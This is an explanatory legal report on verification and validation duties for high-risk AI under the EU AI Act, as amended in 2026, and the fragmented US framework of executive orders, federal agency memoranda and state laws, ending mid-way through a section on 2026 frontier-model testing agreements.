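# Verification and Validation Duties for High-Risk AI in EU and US Law, and the Evidence That Meets Them

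## What verification and validation mean, and how EU and US law ask for them

Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation confirms that those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose, and that the system meets them. Engineers have long made both checks on aircraft parts, medical devices and laboratory methods before anyone relies on them. Lawmakers now ask for something similar from companies that build AI for uses where mistakes can do serious harm.

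The European Union asks for verification and validation through one general law, the AI Act of 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act classes certain systems as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, systems that score exams, credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system in its work a deployer.

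The United States has no law of this kind. Developers there have to work out their testing duties from presidential orders, sector regulators' rules, state statutes, contracts and the risk of a lawsuit.

### Verification, validation and their neighbours

The definitions above follow CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for AI providers. Under the draft, objective evidence can come from a test, an inspection, a calculation by another method or a review of documents. Validation is verification in which the specified requirements must also be adequate for an intended purpose.

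Suppose a company sells software that marks school essays. The specification requires that at least 95% of its marks on essays by native speakers fall within one point of an experienced examiner's. The company tests this and finds that 97% do, so the software passes verification. An education ministry then buys it for a national exam in which a fifth of the candidates write in their second language, and the software marks those candidates two or three points too low. The software still meets its specification, but the specification was wrong for this use. Only validation, which checks whether the specification suits the exam, could have caught the problem.

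The committee gives the example of a laboratory procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which can also be validated for measuring nitrogen in human serum. Validation is always for a particular purpose, so a developer who moves a system to a new use keeps the old verification but has to validate again. Under the AI Act, the provider may widen the purpose unintentionally, because a claim in a sales brochure can add to what must be validated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that "intended purpose" covers uses described in sales and promotional material as well as in the instructions for use.

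CEN/CLC JTC 21 lists several ways other than bench tests to verify controls on risks to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination: consultation with the people affected or their representatives, trials in real-world conditions, review by independent experts from several fields, and consultation with the public bodies that enforce those rights.

In machine learning, "validation" has a different meaning. Developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters. They use validation data to tune the settings that training does not learn and to help detect overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. They use testing data for an independent evaluation before release. A high score on validation data is weak evidence about the finished system, because the developer has usually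 picked the settings that scored best on those data. Testing data come much closer to what an engineer wants for verification, but they support validation in the engineering sense only if they resemble the conditions of use.

The AI Act defines all three kinds of data. It also requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy against which the provider has "tested and validated" the system, where "validated" has the engineer's sense or one close to it. The Act therefore uses both senses, and readers have to tell from context which one applies.

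Three further terms describe what people do with the results of verification and validation:

- An audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. An auditor may review how a company tests its products without testing any product.
- Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements.
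- Conformity assessment, in the AI Act, is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Some providers may carry it out themselves, while others need an outside organisation.

None of these replaces the underlying checks. A quality management certificate is evidence that a company's procedures are good, but it doesn't measure how often the essay software gets a mark wrong.

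Assurance means using argument and evidence to give someone justified confidence in a claim about a system. Evidence is any recorded information that bears on the claim, such as test results, inspection reports, design records and usage logs. An assurance case is a structured argument, together with its evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes how safety-critical industries use assurance cases, and its definition includes a second party, such as a regulator, to whom the developer owes the argument. That party can then challenge the evidence, the reasoning or the assumptions. Even excellent test results provide assurance only when someone explains why they support the claim.

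### The EU product-safety model

EU law regulates high-risk AI systems much as it regulates products such as lifts and toys. A recital to the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) aligns the Act with the New Legislative Framework, the general scheme for product rules that the EU adopted in 2008.

The scheme is older than the AI Act. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), describes an "Old Approach" in which authorities wrote technical detail into legislation, usually because they doubted that manufacturers would be rigorous about health and safety. Until 1986 such laws also needed unanimity among governments, which made them very slow to pass. In 1979 the Court of Justice held in *Cassis de Dijon* that a member state could keep out another member state's goods only if they failed "essential requirements".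 Legislation therefore needed to contain only those requirements. The Council of Ministers adopted a "New Approach" on that basis in 1985. Its logic still governs the AI Act and works in four steps.

The law begins with essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve or which hazards the manufacturer must deal with, but leave the technical solution open. The AI Act, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

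Standards supply the detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the system meets the legal provisions the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses other technical specifications must demonstrate that they satisfy the essential requirements. According to the Blue Guide, this usually involves an outside assessment body.

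Before releasing a system, the provider assembles technical documentation, completes the conformity assessment and applies the CE marking to declare that the system meets the requirements.

Market surveillance authorities in each EU member state can examine systems already on sale or in use. The provider must also keep collecting information on how its system works in use, in case something needs correcting.

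Ordinarily, no government office approves a product before it goes on sale. The law relies mainly on the provider's own evidence, which has to be good enough to pass an inspection that may come years later or never. This arrangement is reasonable where engineers have long agreed on safe limits, but it is harder to apply to AI. For example, nobody has settled what error rate is "appropriate" for software that marks essays. Until a standard or an authority does, the provider has to choose a figure and defend it.

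The model may change. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission plans to review the New Legislative Framework along with the EU's regulations on standardisation and market surveillance, in a package called the "European product act".

### The US pattern

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal statute on AI safety. Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's review from June, found no comprehensive federal law on developing or deploying AI, although a 269-page draft bill had just begun to circulate in the House. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).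 Bipartisan talks on AI safety had also stalled in the Senate, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

Those elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that new legislation would still have to survive a presidential veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, considers a federal standard possible and expects the present patchwork to continue after the midterms.

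The patchwork has five main parts, and they differ a good deal in how firmly they bind.

Executive orders can be made and revoked faster than other kinds of law. The 2023 order on AI required laboratories building frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability, to share safety test results with the federal government. Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) recounts that President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, sets up a framework for developers to submit unreleased models voluntarily. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes the word "voluntary" and reports that the administration finished the framework in August but declined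 to publish it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes the administration intervening case by case without clear rules. This makes verification difficult, because it needs a specified requirement and outsiders cannot check a system against terms the government has not published.

Sector regulators apply older statutes to AI in their fields. PolicyRisk, an online reference work, gives the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical AI and the Federal Trade Commission's over consumer protection as examples. What a developer must prove therefore depends heavily on what the system is for. A diagnostic tool may be subject to a regulator's detailed expectations about clinical evidence, while the essay software may have no sector regulator.

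State legislatures have filled some of the gaps. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents (Center Forward, 2026). Colorado has a broader AI law that also covers organisations deploying AI tools, and in August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules to implement it, according to the law firm Proskauer. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order against such state laws (The Markup, *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing new ones.

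Procurement and liability law also give developers reasons to test. A public agency that buys an AI system can write tests, thresholds and access to results into the contract, which binds the supplier to provide them. Liability law mostly applies after the event, and no official orders a test beforehand, but a developer facing a claim for negligence or a defective product will want records showing what it tested and why it thought that was enough.

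### Four kinds of obligation

The common phrase "requires AI testing" covers legal obligations that call for quite different evidence. A law may oblige a developer to run tests, to achieve a result, or to document or report something. A developer's voluntary promises may also bind it, more or less firmly.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers must test a system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. The natural evidence of this testing is a dated plan and a full set of results. The testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements. Without this second requirement, a company could run the test, fail it, release the system anyway and still have met the duty to test.

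That addition creates a duty of result, as does the Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy. The obligation concerns the system itself, and tests are only evidence of whether it has been met. A provider that releases a system with inadequate accuracy has not complied, however diligently it tested. If the system is accurate but the records are poor, the provider may have met this particular duty but will struggle to prove it.

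Duties to document or report are different again, because a company can meet them by reporting unfavourable results, as long as the report is true and complete. California's SB 53 mostly imposes duties of this kind. The 2023 order, as Loesel describes it, required laboratories to share test results, but a duty to share results does not by itself require anyone to produce them. The AI Act's documentation duty goes further. The technical file must demonstrate that the system complies, so a provider cannot honestly write one for a system that does not.

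Promises are the least binding of the four. Under the Commission's AI Pact, companies can pledge to meet the AI Act's key obligations ahead of time, but breaking such a pledge does not in itself break the Act. A promise becomes enforceable, however, when a customer writes it into a contract, and a public claim about safety testing that never took place may count as deception under consumer protection law.

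States can also reward work that they don't require. Texas shields a company from prosecution if the company finds its own violation through internal review and has a risk-management programme that substantially complies with a recognised framework, the Cato Institute reports. One such framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that cannot require companies to adopt it. A Texas developer may ignore the framework, but it then gives up a possible defence.

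## When the EU AI Act applies and what testing it requires

A company's duty to test a product under the AI Act depends on whether the product is an AI system, whether it is high-risk, whether the company is its provider, and whether the duty has started to apply. It makes sense to check these in order, because a "no" to any of them usually means the Act does not require the company to test the product.

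The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote, so a spreadsheet that adds up marks by a teacher's formula does not qualify. But a system need not learn from data to qualify. The European Union's Omnibus lists "symbolic AI and expert systems" among the technologies that assessment bodies may apply to examine.

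The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems developed solely for scientific research. It also applies to companies outside the EU. An American developer is covered if it sells a system in the EU, and may be covered even without selling there if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for trials in real-world conditions. The Act's requirement to test before release is best read as a condition of releasing the system. A company that abandons a prototype does not have to produce a test report, but once it sells the system it must be able to show what it tested beforehand.

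### Finding out whether a system is high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Annex I) or because of its intended use (Annex III). The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this classification. The latest version is still a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

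Even the final guidelines won't be binding. In the part on general principles, the European Commission notes that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A provider would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* describes the draft as a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems, and adds that national authorities should follow the same approach. A provider can lawfully classify its system differently, but it will need good written reasons.

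Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how the provider describes it. Another law firm's summary, Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, stresses that providers must state a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. That statement also determines what the tests must cover, so a vague one makes both the classification and the scope of testing unclear.

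### Products under Annex I

A product-related system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by an Annex I law, or a safety component of one. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body examines the product before sale.

The Omnibus narrowed part of the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But the Omnibus kept the part of the 2024 definition that covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. Article 6(1b) repeats that rule for health and safety and overrides the exclusion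 in Article 6(1a).

AI software that extends an infusion pump's battery life is a safety component if a fault in it can stop the pump while a patient depends on it, even though the manufacturer may call the software performance optimisation. The narrowing is therefore smaller than it first looks, and mainly helps providers whose software can fail without hurting anyone.

Some products need a third-party assessment only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference. Under Article 6(1c), that assessment no longer counts towards making their AI high-risk.

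Of the two sections in Annex I, only Section A brings systems directly under the Act's testing duties. It covers products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B covers cars, trains, ships' equipment, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Little of the Act applies to Section B products beyond the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world trials and a set of amendments to other laws. The requirements for these products must come from each sector's own legislation.

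The Omnibus's largest change of this kind concerns machinery. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in the parent law. The new rules must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled press will therefore still have to test it, but under the Machinery Regulation.

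Aviation was in Section B from the start. The Omnibus filled gaps in the aviation safety regulation, so that more of the Commission's future rules on AI safety components must take Articles 8 to 15 into account. "Take into account" is weaker than "reflect", and the aviation amendments don't mention the quality management duties of Article 17. An aviation developer cannot yet determine its testing duties from the AI Act and must follow the aviation rules.

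The AI Act's duties may also become less uniform across Section A. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit individual duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. Medical device law, for example, may eventually replace part of the Act's testing regime for those devices.

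### Uses under Annex III

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The education entry includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, so essay-marking software is high-risk even though it is not part of a regulated product.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task; improve the result of work a person has already completed; detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, except after proper human review; or prepare for an assessment. A recital gives the example of software that checks a teacher's past marks and flags possible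 departures from the teacher's usual pattern, which can qualify. Software that proposes the mark would be much less likely to qualify.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health or behaviour. Many systems that score or rank individuals fit this definition.

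A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register. The provider is exempt from the testing duties but may still want some test evidence. If it says its software does not materially influence examiners' marks, records of how often examiners change a mark after seeing a flag would help support the claim.

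### Who must comply, and from when

A provider does not have to be a software company or charge for its system. An exam board that builds marking software and uses it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer or reseller can also become the provider, for instance by putting its own name on a high-risk system.

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026), and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027). The Omnibus's recitals attribute the delay to late standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

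Some systems belong to both classes. Software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device under Annex I. The Omnibus requires the provider of such a system to follow the product law's assessment procedure, but it includes no rule for choosing between the two dates, so it is safer to assume the earlier one applies.

Article 111 exempts many systems that are already on the market. If a provider lawfully releases one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The AI Act would therefore allow a company to release marking software for private schools in November 2027 and sell it untested for years. But AI developers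 revise their products often, and few will want to leave a design unchanged for that long.

### What the duties say

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act (Chapter III, Section 2) set the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 17 adds duties about how the provider organises its work. The *Article 9*, *Article 15* and *Article 17* pages of the Commission's online AI Act Explorer give the amended wording. The table sorts the main provisions by the kind of obligation they create.

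| Provision | Central wording or content | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(6), first sentence | Test to identify "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures" | Run tests |
| Article 9(6), second sentence | Testing must ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose" and comply with Section 2 | Achieve a result |
| Article 9(8) | Test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Run tests |
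| Article 10(3) | Training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as complete and error-free as possible | Achieve a result, for the data |
| Article 13(3)(b) | Instructions must give the accuracy against which the system "has been tested and validated" | Document |
| Article 15(1) | Systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Achieve a result |
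| Article 15(3) | Instructions must declare accuracy levels and metrics | Document |
| Article 17(1)(b) and (d) | Written procedures for "design verification" and for "examination, test and validation" | Document procedures and carry them out |

Under Article 9, the provider also tests the system during development to find out which safeguards work. Even if the system passes its final tests before release, Article 9(5) still requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't say who judges this, so the provider decides first and an authority may review the decision later.

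The word "prior" in Article 9(8) means that a provider must set its thresholds before testing. A provider breaks this rule if it runs its test, finds that 91% of marks fall within one point of an examiner's, and only then writes a limit of 90% into the plan, even if 90% would have been a defensible limit. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds". The most natural reading is a limit on how often something happens, such as an error rate, since nobody can expect a statistical system to be right every time.

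Article 10 requires testing data to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. A test set of native speakers' essays would fail this requirement for a system that grades a national exam with many second-language candidates. For systems developed without training, such as hand-built expert systems, the Omnibus keeps these rules for the testing data alone.

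The Omnibus also moved the rules on sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough. The provider must restrict access to the data and later delete it. This permission allows some tests that data protection law might otherwise prevent, since comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group.

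Article 13 covers the instructions that accompany the system. They must state the accuracy found in testing, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups. This is formally a duty to document, but a provider cannot honestly meet it without testing the system. A provider that knows poor handwriting scans will make the system less accurate in schools must say so, even if the system scored well in the laboratory.

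Article 15 requires an appropriate level of performance throughout the system's lifecycle, so a good result at release isn't sufficient. It doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or robustness, and Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The conference paper *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds a gap between the article's legal terms and those of machine-learning research. It interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. This interpretation gives engineers a general aim, but they still have to decide which disruptions to test and how much loss of performance to tolerate.

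Evidence gathered under another law can sometimes show that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus added a rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting them if it satisfies the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The rule doesn't extend to accuracy or to non-malicious faults.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures by which a company controls its work. The procedures must cover tests before, during and after development and specify how often to run them. A provider that doesn't fully apply the relevant harmonised standards must also document how it will otherwise ensure compliance. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is non-binding and offers some help until the standards are ready. The draft standard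 prEN 18286 sets out procedures in more detail.

### Whether this amounts to verification and validation

The Act never says in so many words that providers must "verify and validate" their systems. The duty follows from reading its provisions together.

Article 9(8) requires the provider to set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. The metrics and thresholds serve as the specified requirements for verification, and the test results serve as the evidence. Under Article 9(6), testing must also cover compliance with all of Section 2, and Article 17 requires procedures for design verification. A provider that does all this has verified its system, even if it doesn't call the work verification.

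Article 9(8) is also the main basis for requiring validation, because it says the metrics and thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider cannot show that without asking whether its specification suits the use. Two other provisions support this requirement. Article 9(6) requires the system to perform consistently for its intended purpose, and Article 10 ties the test data to the people and setting concerned.

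The Act specifies almost nothing else about the testing method. Articles 9 and 15 set no minimum accuracy, maximum error rate, sample size or confidence level. They don't name a benchmark or prescribe a type of experiment, and Article 9(7) makes trials in real-world conditions optional. The Act also imposes no general duty to hire an independent tester. Conformity assessment involves an outside body for certain biometric systems and some products, but a provider of essay-marking software can run its own tests and assess the results itself.

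Validation can therefore be weaker under the Act than a careful engineer would like. Providers must analyse risks to fundamental rights, but Article 9 doesn't require them to ask students or teachers whether the chosen error measure captures the harm that matters. A company might report the average error in marks and miss the few candidates who lose a university place because of a large error. An authority could object that the metric was inappropriate, but only if it noticed the problem.

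### How much freedom "appropriate" leaves

Some providers may argue that, because the Act gives no figures, each provider decides what is "appropriate" and complies if it meets its own standard, even a low one.

This reading has some merit, because the law does give providers a choice of metric, method and pass mark. Parliament and the Council could have written numbers into the Act or told the Commission to set them, but they left much to standards that providers don't have to follow. They had good reasons for this. An accuracy figure that suits essay marking would make no sense for a system that controls a gas supply, and any figure written in 2024 would have become outdated.

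But the choice is open to review. Article 8 requires high-risk systems to comply with Section 2, taking into account their intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" refer to what the field as a whole accepts, so a provider can't rely on its own past performance alone. Suppose experienced examiners agree with one another to within one point on 96% of essays, and several products on the market come close. A provider that sets its limit at 60% because its software can't do better will struggle to defend the figure. The state of the art can also help a provider. If nobody can yet make marking software resist a certain attack, an authority should take that into account, although the provider would still have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

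Article 17(2) does not support the relaxed reading for small companies. Under it, providers should implement quality management in proportion to their size, and the Omnibus amended the paragraph to specifically mention small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps". But the amendment kept the second sentence, which requires providers of any size to respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required" for their systems to comply. A start-up with six employees may keep a shorter set of procedures than a multinational, but its size does not justify less accurate essay marking.

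The penalties are further evidence that providers can't define compliance for themselves, since there would then be very little to fine. Article 99(4) penalises breaches of Articles 8 to 15 indirectly, through Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet those requirements and to demonstrate this when an authority makes a reasoned request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

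The grounds for fines are wider for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, including many built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Omnibus lets the Office fine providers of these systems for infringing any applicable provision of the Act. It also lets the Office impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until providers comply with its decisions.

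For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000, and may worry more about being ordered to withdraw its only product.

None of this settles whether a provider should choose 93% or 95%. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no authority has enforced them and no court has ruled on an "appropriate" threshold. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which may narrow the range of acceptable thresholds. Courts also expect rules that carry penalties to be reasonably foreseeable, so it is hard to punish a provider for a considered choice on a question that experts dispute. The relaxed reading of the duty is wrong, but in close cases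 authorities and courts will probably side with providers that reasoned carefully and kept records.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These models can do too many things to be validated against a single intended purpose, so Article 55 is about finding dangers. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. Unlike Article 9(8), Article 55 doesn't mention thresholds fixed in advance. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although models released before then have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce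 it since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance, but according to the Omnibus's recitals, such codes do not give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code's signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.

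## The 2023 US executive order and the frontier-model rules that followed

The United States placed duties on developers of the most capable models before the EU did in Article 55 of the AI Act. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, describes section 4.2 of the order as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements". The section certainly required reporting, but it is much less clear that it required testing.

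### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. The duty therefore began at the planning stage. The term covers models trained on broad data that can do many different tasks, including some that seriously threaten security, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The order relied for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

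Commerce had to decide which models to include. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, presumably because a far smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines shared a fast network in one data centre and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

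Model developers had to report on three subjects:

- current and planned training, including how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output: who owned them, who held them, and how the company kept them secure;
- the results of red-team testing, another name for adversarial testing, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

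Section 4.2 came closest to imposing a testing duty in its provisions on red-team testing. Companies had to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST had yet to write. Until then, they had to report the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, so a company that had conducted no such tests could truthfully report that it had no results. The dangers were help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

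Section 4.2 never told companies to run the tests whose results they had to report. Once NIST finished its guidance, the reporting duty would arguably have implied a stronger duty to test, since nobody can report a model's performance in a test that never took place, but an implied duty would have been a weak basis for penalties. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, because the leading laboratories were already red-teaming their models.

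The order also set no pass mark and left companies to choose their own safety objectives. A company could have reported that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, released the model anyway, and still complied with section 4.2. The section refers to verifying the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, but this concerns what American industry can supply and has little to do with whether a particular model meets its specification.

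### From the order to a reporting rule

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to submit reports, including safety test results. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal would have required developers and owners of large clusters to report every quarter and then answer the Bureau's questions. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the reports would have included plans for the following six months. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but raised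 the network-speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The Bureau proposed to put the rule among its regulations on industrial base surveys, which the government uses to collect information about industries that matter to defence. This supports the narrower reading of section 4.2. The government can use a survey to ask a manufacturer how it tests its products, but the survey doesn't set a standard for those products. The Bureau had not issued a final rule when the order ended.

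NIST's guidance was also incomplete. In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a first draft of guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models. A second draft followed in January 2025, days before the revocation. Section 4.2 had made the content of red-team reports depend on finished guidance, so the red-team reporting duty never took its intended form.

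NIST also obtained access to models by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. It notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

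### Testing the government's own AI

The most demanding testing rules from the 2023 order applied to federal agencies. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which covered AI that affects people's safety or rights. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess the impact of each such system, test its performance in a real-world context, and have it evaluated by someone not directly involved in developing it. An agency that could not do this had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

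This comes much closer to validation than anything in section 4.2. An agency that buys software to prioritise disability claims has to find out whether the software works on its own claims and with its own staff, which the supplier's benchmark scores can't show.

Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The revocation ended the reporting duty in section 4.2 and removed the main basis for the proposed rule. NIST's documents remained available, since they had never been binding. M-24-10 also stayed in effect, because it rested partly on statutes about the government's use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

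Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The new memorandum merges the two earlier categories and puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but it keeps a duty to test. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must:

- test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and prepare a plan for reducing the risks;
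- complete an impact assessment that covers the system's intended purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects;
- obtain a review from someone in the agency who did not work on the system, and have a named official accept the remaining risk.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must also monitor the system in use, train its operators, and give those affected a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. M-25-21 contains no accuracy figures or error limits, so the agency must decide what result is good enough.

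These requirements bind software companies indirectly, through their contracts with agencies. M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, applies to new solicitations from autumn 2025. It requires agencies to include contract terms that let them meet M-25-21's requirements and keep checking the system's performance. If the vendor won't disclose its model or data, the agency still has to test the system, perhaps by querying it and observing its answers, or by sending the vendor evaluation data to run and return the results. A vendor that wants federal customers should expect agencies to request test evidence and its contracts to require it.

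### Voluntary access and export controls in 2026

In May 2026 the administration signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test frontier models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

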